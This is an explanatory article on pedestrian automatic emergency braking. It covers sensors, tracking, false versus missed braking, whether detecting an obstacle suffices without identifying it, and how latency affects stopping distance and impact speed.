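# Pedestrian detection for automatic emergency braking: when detecting an obstacle is enough

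## How a car brakes for a pedestrian by itself

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not acted. Pedestrian AEB does this for people on foot. In its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) includes three functions in AEB: a warning to the driver, braking if the driver does not respond, and extra braking if the driver presses the pedal too weakly. NHTSA counted 6,272 pedestrian deaths on US roads in 2019. In about two thirds of them, the front of a car or other light vehicle struck the person, the type of crash that a forward-looking system has some chance of preventing.

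The first Volvo system to brake for pedestrians, introduced in 2010, looked for a human shape. Lindman, Ödblom and colleagues report in *Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality* that it could reliably detect a person only if the camera's picture contained a human outline, including the legs. A system might instead brake for anything solid that is in the car's path or soon will be, without distinguishing a child from a deer or a fallen sofa. The engineers chose to look for a human outline because of the way the parts of the system work together.

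### From sensor to brake

A car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a person steps off the kerb and starts to cross at 5 km/h (1.4 metres per second). At that moment the person is 28 metres ahead of the bumper and 2.8 metres to the side of the car's centre line. If neither changes speed or course, the car will hit the person two seconds later.

The sensors first measure what is ahead. In the Volvo system, a radar in the grille sent out radio waves and measured a distance, closing speed and direction from each echo, while a camera behind the windscreen took a stream of black-and-white pictures. The radar covered an arc of 15 degrees and the camera 48. Our pedestrian stands about 6 degrees off the car's axis, which is within the camera's view and just inside the radar's. If the pedestrian were half as far ahead with the same sideways offset, only the camera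 would cover the spot.

Software then has to detect objects from the measurements, establishing that something is there, where it is and how it moves, and track each object from one measurement to the next. *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002) describes a prototype built on a Volvo V70 that did this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy data. For each object, the filter keeps an estimate of position, velocity and rate of turn, along with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It predicts where the object should be at the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that measurement, with smaller moves for noisier sensors.

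The same filter can run forward without new measurements, and its uncertainty then widens with every step. The V70's software did this for up to 1.5 seconds ahead and computed a probability of collision:

P(collision) = ∬_D f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the probability density of the object's position relative to the car, and D is the area in which the two bodies would overlap. The formula depends on the object's size, through D, but not on what the object is.

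Many systems use a simpler quantity, time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. For the pedestrian above, it is 28 ÷ 13.9, or about 2.0 seconds. The system brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold. If the threshold were one second, for example, the car would start braking one second later, 14 metres from the person.

To predict a collision, the system needs the pedestrian's sideways motion as well as the time to collision. If the person stops at the edge of the lane, the distance along the road shrinks exactly as it would if they kept walking, but the car drives past. *Development of Pre-Crash Safety System with Pedestrian Collision Avoidance Assist*, a 2013 paper by Hayashi, Inomata and colleagues at Toyota, describes one solution. The software extends the person's course relative to the car until it crosses the line of the front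 bumper. It divides that line into segments and counts how often the crossing point falls in each over a short period. If the count in one segment reaches a threshold, a collision is probable. When a person stops at the roadside, the points scatter over several segments, and the count in each should stay below the threshold.

The braking threshold depends on the driver as well as the physics. Toyota set its system to begin braking only when an ordinary driver could no longer avoid the crash by braking or steering. The warning comes before that point. Braking earlier would interfere with drivers who had the situation under control, and drivers might learn to leave the braking to the car. Volvo's system also waited longer when the driver could still steer around the person. If the driver was already braking, that counted as extra evidence of danger, and the system could brake sooner.

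Once the software has decided to brake, a control unit sends the brakes a required deceleration. The car may not slow at that rate, because worn pads, a heavy load or a slippery road all affect braking. Toyota's system therefore keeps recalculating the required deceleration from the remaining distance and speed, while adjusting the brake command to make the actual deceleration match.

The outcome for the pedestrian depends on the system. Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010) report in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* that Volvo's system could avoid a crash at speeds up to 35 km/h and, at higher speeds, reduce the impact speed by 35 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would still hit the pedestrian, at about 15 km/h in the best case.

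### What camera, radar and lidar measure

A camera records shape, colour and texture in fine detail, and it places an object accurately from side to side. Volvo's first camera spread 640 pixels over its 48-degree field of view, so a person half a metre wide and 28 metres away was only about 13 pixels across, but that is still enough to show some shape. Distance is harder to judge because a single camera does not measure it directly. Software has to infer it, for instance from an object's apparent size or, with a stereo camera, by comparing two pictures taken side by side. Cameras also depend on light from elsewhere. According to *Collision warning system*, a section of Volvo Cars' owner's manual for the S60, pedestrian detection switched off in darkness and in tunnels, even with the street lamps lit. Toyota addressed this problem on the Lexus LS of 2012 by lighting the road with near-infrared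 projectors.

Radar has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It measures distance and closing speed directly, and darkness, rain, fog and snow affect it little. But its sideways resolution is low, and *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes that its points are too sparse to describe an object's outline well. People are especially hard to detect because they reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do. To detect pedestrians, Toyota's engineers had to lower the echo strength that counted as a detection, and metal objects lying on the road could then register too. Jansson and colleagues had already noted that a tin can may return a strong echo.

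Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The cloud is far denser than radar's, and lidar measures distance more directly than a camera does. It works at night because it supplies its own light. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) lists its drawbacks as cost, large amounts of data, and poor performance in heavy rain or fog. Lidar is still less common than radar and cameras for emergency braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the proposal that preceded the US rule, described existing systems as using mainly radar and cameras, with lidar and heat-sensing cameras emerging.

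Combining camera and radar makes sense because each measures well what the other measures badly. Radar supplies distance and speed, and the camera supplies width, height and some idea of what the object is. Checking one sensor against the other also reduces false targets, which may be the larger benefit for braking. The camera can rule out a manhole cover that produces a strong radar echo, and the radar can rule out a poster of a person because it produces no echo at the right distance and speed. Lindman and colleagues give this as the reason for combining the two, since fewer false targets allow hard, early braking at an acceptable risk of braking unnecessarily. Volvo Car USA's *Pedestrian and Cyclist Detection with full auto brake* explains that in Volvo's system, the radar finds an object and the camera then confirms that it is a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian.

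### Missed braking and false braking

A braking system can fail by not braking, or not braking in time, for a real obstacle. This is missed braking. It can also brake hard when no collision threatened, which is false braking; drivers call it phantom braking. Suppose that on 10,000 occasions something appears ahead of a car, and that on 50 of them a collision really is coming. The counts are invented:

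| | Car brakes | Car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Collision threatens | 40 | 10 (missed braking) |
| No collision threatens | 20 (false braking) | 9,930 |

Recall, the share of real obstacles that triggered an alarm, is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. The car responds correctly on 99.7 percent of all occasions, but one in three emergency stops happens with no real obstacle. Harmless occasions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many false stops.

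Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the software requires stronger evidence before it brakes, false stops might fall from 20 to 5 and correct ones from 40 to 32. Precision then rises to 86 percent and recall drops to 64 percent. Jansson and colleagues begin their paper with this conflict, stating that no design can fully meet the goals of avoiding every collision and never intervening wrongly. They ranked the second goal higher because drivers would not accept a system that braked without cause and the law would not allow one that created hazards of its own.

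Their prototype made both errors. It did not brake falsely in the simulated scenarios meant to provoke false braking. But when the team drove the car in real traffic with the automatic braking disconnected, the software sometimes called for braking without cause, mostly at low speed with many objects close by. Bad measurements and badly started tracks seemed to be the cause; the team found no clear case of a wrong decision about an object that the software had been following for some time. To suppress false targets, the car required its radar and laser sensor to agree. But the laser sensor sometimes failed to register the inflatable car used as the test obstacle, and then the prototype did not brake. The team concluded that classifying targets accurately was essential for correct decisions. This counts against the idea that detecting an obstacle's presence is enough, though the evidence comes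 from two narrow-angle sensors of 2002, each taking ten readings a second.

### Assisting a driver and replacing one

AEB is a form of driver assistance. A person drives, and the system acts only when the driver has failed to. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership of carmakers and the US regulator, puts AEB at Level 0 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Level 0 means no driving automation, so the person does all of the driving, with some help in emergencies. At Level 1 the system continuously handles either steering or speed (adaptive cruise control, for example, handles speed), and at Level 2 it handles both while the person supervises. Self-driving starts at Level 3, where the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

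If automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, and the car is no less safe than one without the system. But braking for nothing creates a new danger, so designers of driver assistance tend to be cautious about when the car brakes. Transport Canada tells drivers that the technology does not replace their attention, that it may not work at night or in heavy rain, snow or fog, and that they can override the braking, for example by turning the wheel. A self-driving car has no attentive driver to respond to what it misses. It also has to choose lanes, obey signals and give way, which AEB does not do.

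### From the first systems to most new cars

Toyota dates its first commercial pre-crash system to 2003. Volvo's first two generations of collision warning with automatic braking responded to vehicles ahead and braked at no more than 5 m/s², about half of what good tyres allow on a dry road. The third generation, introduced with the S60 of model year 2011, also responded to pedestrians, at driving speeds up to 80 km/h, and could brake fully, at up to 10 m/s². Volvo Cars announced it as a world first. Coelingh and colleagues, who worked on it, wrote only that they knew of no other system on the market that could automatically avoid a crash with a pedestrian.

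In a forecast by the manufacturer, Lindman and colleagues estimated that the system would prevent 24 percent of deaths among pedestrians struck by the front of a car. They reconstructed German crashes from 1999 to 2007 in a simulator, then reran them with the braking software switched on, assuming every car had it. The simulated system avoided 30 percent of the collisions and lowered the impact speed in 61 percent of cases. It would have lowered the impact speed in 86 percent of cases if it had also worked in the dark.

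Pedestrian AEB spread quickly among nine manufacturers that make up about 80 percent of the US market. PARTS found it on 1.4 percent of their model year 2015 vehicles and 91.9 percent of their model year 2023 vehicles, counting vehicles built by the end of July 2023. The manufacturers decided which vehicles qualified, and PARTS did not test the systems' performance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary 2016 agreement had kept their promise to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The required performance was modest. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph with a vehicle as the target.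 IIHS adds that current systems typically detect pedestrians too, and that many perform far better than the agreement required. A federal rule will require pedestrian braking from 2029, or from 2031 if the regulator obtains the delay it is seeking.

These shares are for new vehicles. Older cars stay on the road for many years, and the institute's sister organisation for insurance data forecast that 47 percent of registered US vehicles would have some kind of front AEB in 2027 (HLDI, 2023).

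## Presence, motion, identity and scene: what a braking decision needs to know

Volvo's engineers relied on an object's class, and Jansson and colleagues thought it essential, but it may only have made up for something that the sensors of the day measured badly. A system may have four kinds of information about the road ahead:

- presence: something solid is there, at a known place;
- motion: how fast and in which direction it is moving;
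- identity: what it is, for example a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car;
- scene: what the whole situation amounts to, including the other road users, the road layout, the signals, who must give way and what each person probably intends.

Detection covers presence and motion, and neither requires knowing what the object is. One lidar sweep may return a cluster of points 28 metres ahead, half a metre wide and more than a metre tall. This shows that something is there, but not whether it is moving. If the cluster has shifted 14 centimetres to the left by the next sweep, a tenth of a second later, it is crossing at 1.4 metres per second. It could still be a person, a deer or a rolling shopping trolley. A camera image may then show that it is a pedestrian, but not whether the signal is green for them, whether they have noticed the car, or whether they will stop at the traffic island.

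Software does not always determine presence, motion, identity and scene in that order. From a single picture, with no information about motion, it can identify the shape of a person on a poster when no person is there. Identification is therefore a separate judgement with its own errors, not just a more detailed form of detection.

### The argument for braking on detection alone

The case for an emergency brake that does not identify obstacles has four premises:

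1. Whether to brake depends on whether something solid will be in the vehicle path before the car can stop.
2. A system can establish this without identifying the thing.
3. Learning more costs time or adds ways to fail.
4. An unneeded stop costs far less than a missed one.

If all four premises hold, the car should brake as soon as it detects an obstacle that is, or soon will be, in its path, and designers should leave out any further step that must finish before the car can brake. Premises 1 and 2 imply that detection is sufficient. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) share this view in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*. Premises 3 and 4 are the reason to leave out further steps.

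The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a rule of this kind for automated driving. Its *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* plots position along the road horizontally and time vertically. A stationary obstacle forms a vertical band because its position doesn't change. A car moving towards it at constant speed forms a slanting band that eventually meets the obstacle's. When the car brakes, its band steepens until it is vertical. The last safe moment to start braking is the one that stops the car just short of the obstacle. The plot includes the objects' sizes, positions and speeds, but not their class.

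Premise 1 leaves out how bad the collision would be. Driving into an empty box may scratch the paint, while a hard stop to avoid it may do more damage. If the premise fails for this reason, the argument still applies to people and to anything so large that hitting it would always be serious.

An objection to premise 2 would weaken the argument more. Recognising a familiar object is a good way to remove false targets. Identity also helps to predict motion, since a person, unlike a lorry, can stop or turn within a step. If a system cannot establish presence and future position without identity, detection is not enough. Even so, identity would only be evidence about presence or motion, and a better measurement might replace it.

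Whether identification takes extra time depends on the software. Many neural networks that detect objects in images compute the location and label together, so the label adds no delay. A second, independent check can also prevent errors. Without premise 3, a car still need not identify obstacles, but there is no reason to discard a label that adds no delay.

Premise 4 is questionable because false stops can be frequent, and Saffarian, de Winter and Senders (2015) note that unnecessary braking raises the risk of a rear-end collision. If false stops are dangerous, the system has to be surer before it brakes, and identifying the obstacle becomes attractive again as a way to gain that certainty.

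A short calculation shows where identity enters. Let p be the probability that a collision is coming, M the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and F the cost of braking if it is not. The expected cost of not braking is pM, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p)F. Braking is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 times F, the car should brake whenever the probability p is above 1 percent. The object's class does not appear in the formula, but knowing it can change p, because it helps filter out false alarms and predict motion, and M, because it indicates how bad a collision would be.

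A system that does not identify objects has to use an average for M. Suppose that one unidentified object in ten is a person, for whom M is 1,000 times F, and that hitting any of the others would do no harm. The average M is then 100 times F, and the threshold is still about 1 percent. With these invented numbers, not knowing what the object is does not justify driving into it. But nine stops in ten would be for objects that are harmless to hit, and drivers might not tolerate that for long.

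### Where the idea comes from

Cutting, Vishton and Braren (1995) trace psychological research on avoiding collisions back to *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* by Gibson and Crooks (1938). The paper's central idea is the driver's field of safe travel, "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". A parked van and a pedestrian both limit the field, because the car cannot pass through either. Gibson and Crooks held that the field exists on the road whether or not the driver is aware of it, so a driver can misjudge it.

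Shavit (2026) points out in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* that the only number in their account is the field-zone ratio, which is the depth of the field divided by the minimum stopping distance. Suppose something blocks the lane 28 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 10 m/s². The car needs v²/2a, or about 9.7 metres, to stop, so the ratio is 2.9. At 100 km/h it needs about 39 metres, so the ratio falls to 0.7 and the car cannot stop in time. This is a numerical example of premise 1, and the result is the same whatever blocks the lane.

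In a footnote, Gibson and Crooks warned that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Drivers would soon learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same ratio of clear road to stopping distance, which would use up the gain. An emergency brake that acts only at the last moment gives drivers less chance to adapt this way, since most rarely feel it work.

"Unimpeded" refers to the next few seconds as well as the present. A pedestrian walking towards the lane limits the field before entering the lane. A careful driver at a blind corner allows for what may come out before there is anything to detect. Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, had to include such expectations when they turned the 1938 idea into a computation. Their model, presented in *The Field of Safe Motion* (Johnson, Engström and Victor), determines whether a driver still has a collision-free escape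 route, given the driver's physical capabilities and the foreseeable actions of other road users.

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) write in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* that the original field was also a qualitative idea with little experimental support. They put eight people in a driving simulator at a constant 90 km/h and made low blocks, 25 centimetres wide, appear at 77 positions ahead. Only the seven positions in the middle of the lane would have led to a collision if the driver had gone straight on. All eight drivers also responded to blocks that the car would have missed. People therefore leave a margin around the strip of road that the car will cover, at least when steering; the experiment did not let them brake. A braking system that copied this margin would stop for things that the car was going to miss.

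In robotics, *Towards Automatic Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1977) described a computer-controlled vehicle that drove through cluttered surroundings using a television camera. The software chose distinctive patches in one picture, found the matching patches in a similar picture, and worked out distances from the two views. It detected and located objects without identifying them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the much broader claim that a mobile robot can do without a model of the world. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most researchers thought such a robot needed a sensing system to build that model, a planning system and an execution system. Brooks instead gave each behaviour, such as wandering or avoiding obstacles, its own connection from sensors to motors, with built-in priorities to settle conflicts. In *Intelligence Without Representation*,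 Brooks (1991) reported that a series of robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He illustrates Brooks's approach with an insect-like creature that has a module called "Stop Short". When the creature's senses register a looming stimulus, one that swells as an object gets close, this module overrides all the others and the creature halts. Kirsh accepts that this works without concepts, and lists avoiding collisions, walking and juggling among the most reactive human activities. He disputes Brooks's larger claim that nearly all intelligent behaviour works this way.

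Simple responses of this kind depend on reliable cues. In one of Kirsh's examples, a robot finds doors by looking for a top right corner and a bottom left corner that are suitably opposed. The method works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody introduces a new kind of door. Kirsh also lists activities that such cues cannot control, beginning with those that involve other agents, because they often require predicting what the others will do. Stopping for a person who is already in front of the car resembles "Stop Short", but deciding whether someone on the pavement is about to step out requires such a prediction.

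In Kirsh's reading, Brooks's approach also assumes a benign world, where the robot can recover from most bad moves. A slow office robot that stops for no reason can start again, and one that bumps into a desk can back away. A car at 50 km/h cannot recover from either mistake this way, so success in offices is good evidence for premise 2 but poor evidence for premise 4.

### Five hard cases

A driver who knew that a stationary cardboard box in the car's path was empty might prefer to run over it, particularly with a lorry close behind. But identifying the object as a cardboard box is not enough to decide whether to brake, because the box could contain tiles, and neither a camera nor a radar measures its weight. When Akula and colleagues tested their golf cart, it braked for a cardboard box, which is sensible as long as stopping has little downside.

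When a plastic bag blows across the road, the braking system has to determine whether anything solid is there. The bag has a visible outline and measurable motion, so a camera-based detector that looks only for shapes may treat it as an obstacle. Labelling the bag correctly would prevent the false stop. Radar might also prevent it, since a thin sheet of plastic reflects little of the signal, but an echo threshold high enough to exclude bags may also exclude pedestrians.

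A steel plate covering roadworks poses the opposite problem. It is solid, lies in the vehicle's path and may return a strong radar echo, yet cars can drive over it. The braking decision depends on the plate's height, which lidar or a stereo camera can measure without identifying the object, provided that the sensor can resolve a few centimetres at the necessary distance. The plate only slightly weakens premise 2, but it shows that "present" has to mean "standing high enough to hit". If workers remove the plate and leave the trench open, premise 1 fails, because the car should stop even though nothing solid is in its path.

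Whether a person on the kerb "will be in the path" depends on what is assumed about their movement. Suppose someone is standing one metre outside the strip the car will sweep, two seconds ahead of it. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) collects several definitions of an unsafe state, which give different results for this person. If the car and the person both keep their present speed and direction, they will not collide. Another method compares all the places each could reach. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the person could be in the path after 0.7 seconds and up to 2.8 metres from their starting point after two, so the two areas overlap. A car that braked for every such overlap would make very little progress along a busy street.

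Identity helps in this case because a person, unlike a post, may step out. A system that uses only presence and motion cannot tell them apart while both are still. But most people at a kerb stay there when a car is close, so the label only raises the estimated probability of a collision and does not settle what the car should do. The system can also wait until the person moves, but it then has less time to brake. Setting the boundary of the path too generously can cause unnecessary braking, as when the golf cart braked in all three tests in which objects stood nearby but outside its path.

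Finally, a person may cross the road carrying a large panel that hides them from the approaching car. Software that looks for a human outline will not find one, so a system that brakes only for recognised pedestrians may not brake. A system that detects a large solid object moving into the car's path will brake, and so will a driver who realises that someone must be carrying the panel. Identification alone gives the worst result here because it assigns the visible surface to the wrong class or to none. Detection can also fail if it relies on a cue that the panel lacks. Akula and colleagues' camera check counted edges in the image, and it rejected a corrugated metal sheet 10.7 metres ahead because it found too few.

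## How much time there is to detect and brake

A car that has to stop for a person covers some ground at full speed while its sensors, software and brakes respond, and more ground while it slows down. Let v be the speed, t the total delay and a the deceleration. The car travels vt during the delay. Its speed then falls steadily from v to zero, so it averages v/2 for a time of v/a and travels another v²/2a. Together:

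stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total | Time to collision at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19.0 m | 1.4 s |
| 72 km/h | 10.0 m | 25.0 m | 35.0 m | 1.8 s |

If the person becomes detectable later than the time in the last column, the car cannot stop before reaching them. The delay accounts for half of the total at 30 km/h but less than a third at 72 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Faster sensing therefore reduces the total proportionally more at low speeds.

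Deceleration depends on the road surface. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. Multiplying the coefficient by gravity (9.8 m/s²) gives the maximum deceleration, so 8 m/s² is a cautious value for a dry road. On packed snow, at 2.5 m/s², the car needs about 45 metres to stop from 50 km/h, including only 7 metres travelled during the half-second delay.

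On a dry road, a small extra delay can add a lot to the impact speed. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a person who appeared 19 metres ahead. With a further 100 milliseconds (ms) of delay, it starts braking 1.4 metres later and reaches the person with 1.4 metres of braking still to do. Its speed at that point is √(2 × 8 × 1.4), or 4.7 metres per second, which is 17 km/h. Impact speed rises fastest over the first few milliseconds of extra delay, because a braking car covers very little distance as it loses its last few km/h. An extra 10 ms gives an impact at 5 km/h, and an extra 200 ms gives one at 24 km/h.

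In a doctoral dissertation on emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, Haus (2021) fitted injury risk curves to US crash records. By these curves, a 30-year-old hit by a car at 17 km/h has an 8 percent risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 70-year-old has a 21 percent risk. At 50 km/h the risks are 66 and 86 percent, so a car that brakes slightly too late to avoid a collision still prevents most of the harm if it slows from 50 to 17 km/h before impact.

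### Where the half second goes

The first part of the delay is exposure, the wait until a sensor records the person. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024) note in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* that driver-assistance cameras take 30 to 45 pictures a second. That leaves 22 to 33 ms between pictures, so a person who appears just after one picture isn't recorded until the next.

Computing adds the next delay. *DaDe* (2022) gives measured delays for StreamYOLO, a neural network that detects objects in driving video. The mean was 23.5 ms when the computer had little else to do and 63 ms under heavy load, and the slowest pictures took 69 and 121 ms respectively. A designer has to allow for the slowest times as well as the average, since a person may step out just when processing is slow.

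A single detection may be an error, so the software usually waits for several successive measurements to confirm it. Suppose a detector reports a false target in one picture out of a hundred, at 30 pictures a second. If one report were enough, the car would find a false target about every three seconds. If two successive pictures had to agree, it would find one every five to six minutes, and if three had to agree, about every nine hours. Each additional picture adds 33 ms of delay. These intervals are optimistic because they assume that errors in successive pictures are unrelated, but a misleading shadow is usually still there in the next picture. Gehrig and Scaramuzza estimate that decisions can take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds longer, or 3 to 15 pictures at this rate, when a road user is poorly lit or partly hidden.

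The system also has to estimate the person's speed. Radar measures closing speed directly, but a person crossing the road moves mostly sideways, and the software has to work out that motion from successive positions. Suppose the system can locate the person to within about 10 centimetres in each picture. A line fitted through four successive positions gives the sideways speed with a typical error of 1.3 metres per second, which is nearly walking speed. Ten positions, spread over 0.3 seconds, reduce the error to 0.3 metres per second. The system can use the same pictures to confirm that the person is real, so the two tasks together take less time than the sum of their separate times.

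Finally, the brakes take time to respond. Haus used a mechanical delay of about 0.2 seconds as the typical value and assumed that deceleration then increases by 3 m/s² every tenth of a second (30 m/s³). Reaching 8 m/s² takes 0.27 seconds. Since the car is already slowing during that time, the build-up adds about as much stopping distance as another 0.13 seconds without braking.

| Part of the delay | Time | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
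|---|---|---|
| Exposure | up to 22–33 ms | 0.3–0.5 m |
| Computing, image detector | 24–63 ms on average, 121 ms at worst | 0.3–0.9 m, 1.7 m at worst |
| Confirmation, in poor conditions | up to 100–500 ms | 1.4–6.9 m |
| Speed estimation (illustrative) | 300 ms, overlapping with confirmation | 4.2 m |
| Brake response | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Brake build-up | equivalent to 130 ms | 1.9 m |

The brakes account for about 0.33 seconds of the delay. Waiting for a picture and 60 ms of computing bring the total to roughly 0.42 seconds, so the half second used in the stopping-distance table leaves time for only two more pictures to confirm the detection. If confirmation and speed estimation take 0.3 seconds, the total delay is about 0.72 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h needs 22 metres to stop instead of 19.

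### Braking late on purpose

The system may detect a pedestrian in good time and still not brake. It acts only if the driver does not, so it has to leave the driver some time to act. When the car is two seconds from a pedestrian, the system cannot distinguish an inattentive driver from one who is about to brake or steer normally.

A system that leaves the driver time to steer away has to wait longer before braking. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² needs √(2 × 1 / 5), or about 0.63 seconds, to move one metre to the side at any speed. Full braking has to begin at a time to collision of v/2a, which increases with speed. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², this is 0.52 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h. The two times are equal at about 36 km/h. Above that speed, a driver with enough room can still steer around the person after it is too late to stop. A system that waits until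 the driver can no longer avoid the crash, as Toyota's engineers intended theirs to do, will therefore often reduce the impact speed at higher speeds instead of preventing the crash.

A car travelling at 50 km/h is 13.9 metres from a person when the time to collision is one second. If it sends the brake command at that moment, it loses the equivalent of 4.6 metres while the brakes respond and build up force. That leaves 9.3 metres for a stop that needs 12.1, so the car hits the person at about 24 km/h, even if the sensors and software made no error and took no time. Sending the command 1.2 seconds before the predicted collision would have prevented it. Braking at one second still delays the car's arrival by about a quarter of a second, in which a walking person covers another 30 centimetres and may get clear.

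Braking deliberately late also gives the software time to work. If a person has been in view for two seconds when the time to collision falls to one second, the system has had those two seconds to detect, confirm, identify and track them without delaying the braking. Latency makes the car travel farther before braking only when the person comes into view so late that the system is still processing when it should brake.

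### What latency does in real crashes

Haus, Sherony and Gabler estimated how often this happens by recalculating real US pedestrian crashes as if the cars had had pedestrian AEB. They used 338 crashes, involving 346 people aged 15 or over, that investigators had reconstructed in detail between 1994 and 1998. They weighted the sample to match the vehicle types and injuries in police reports from 2011 to 2015.

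For each crash, the researchers estimated how long the person had been detectable by dividing the distance they walked in the road with nothing blocking the view by a typical walking speed for their age. The researchers also needed the car's speed before any braking, but the records gave only its speed at impact. They therefore calculated each crash for a driver who brakes early and gently and for one who brakes late and harder, and expected the truth to lie between the two.

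They then added an emergency brake that could trigger at a time to collision between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, with a mechanical delay between 0 and 0.3 seconds. If the person had been detectable for longer than the trigger time and the delay combined, the car braked at the trigger time despite the delay. Otherwise it braked as soon as the delay had passed. The team used the new impact speed to recalculate the risks of death and serious injury.

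The best system, with a trigger time of 1.5 seconds and no delay, reduced the risk of death by 84 to 87 percent and the risk of serious injury by 83 to 87 percent. Earlier triggers and shorter delays both helped. In crashes that still happened, the average reduction in speed ranged from 10 to 30 km/h, depending on the system and the assumed driver. In many of these crashes, the person was detectable only briefly or the road was wet or icy.

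Haus calls these results the maximum potential of the system. The simulated sensors never failed, and the system recognised a pedestrian and a collision course instantly, so its delay covered only the brakes, not computing or confirmation. The percentages also apply only to the types of crash that such a system could affect, which account for about 69 percent of US pedestrian deaths and 56 percent of pedestrians struck. The method counted distance in lanes 3 metres wide, so anyone who had crossed one whole lane in clear view was detectable for at least two seconds. That is longer than the latest combination of trigger and delay required, so latency could not affect the result for that person.

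The dissertation also estimates in three ways how long people were detectable before a crash. Judging by how far they had walked in the road, 80 percent had been there for more than a second. In videos of crashes and near-crashes, 90 percent were visible for at least a second. In simulations with different sensors, 75 to 90 percent were detectable for more than a second. The median pedestrian in the simulations was 6.4 metres from the car one second before impact, which suggests that many of the cars were moving at only about 23 km/h. A car at that speed can stop within 5.8 metres, including a half-second delay. At 50 km/h, one second's warning is not enough to stop in time. Fast detection matters most for the minority of people who appear in the last second, and for those who appear slightly earlier in front of a faster car.

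### Accuracy against latency

A more elaborate detector makes fewer errors in each picture but takes longer, so the scene has changed by the time it produces a result. Researchers usually test detectors on stored pictures, with no penalty for slowness. *SPARK* (2026), a paper on autonomous racing, points out that nuScenes, a widely used set of driving tests, does not measure detection latency.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a way to measure a detector's speed and accuracy in one score. They played driving video at its real speed of 30 frames a second and, at every new frame, compared the detector's latest finished answer with where the objects were at that moment. A slow detector therefore lost points for objects that had moved in the meantime. The score was average precision, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. It counts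 a detection as right only if the label is correct and the box drawn around the object overlaps the true one closely enough.

| Method | Time per picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, stored pictures | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, real time | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, real time | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector, real time | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Same, with better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
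| Same, with forecasting as well | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Forecasting and a more detailed picture | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fastest detector was no better than the slowest. To finish before the next picture arrived, it worked on an image shrunk to a fifth of its original width and height, and it scored zero on small objects, which on a road include distant people. The best result came at an intermediate speed, which Li and colleagues call a "sweet spot". Scheduling helped because waiting a few milliseconds for a new picture was sometimes better than starting on one about to go out of date. Forecasting used a Kalman filter to move each box to the object's predicted current position, which took less than 2 ms. With forecasting, the best choice was a slower and more accurate detector.

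Later work has made the forecast part of the detector. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), which introduced StreamYOLO, builds on the fact that a detector faster than the interval between pictures always gives its answer in time for the next picture, so it only has to learn to predict that one. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to detectors that use six cameras to place objects in three dimensions, and allowed for running times that vary from picture to picture. On a small computer, their method scored 35.3 while producing 1.8 results a second. A version without their form of prediction scored only 33.4, even though they had sped it up to 3.4 results a second.

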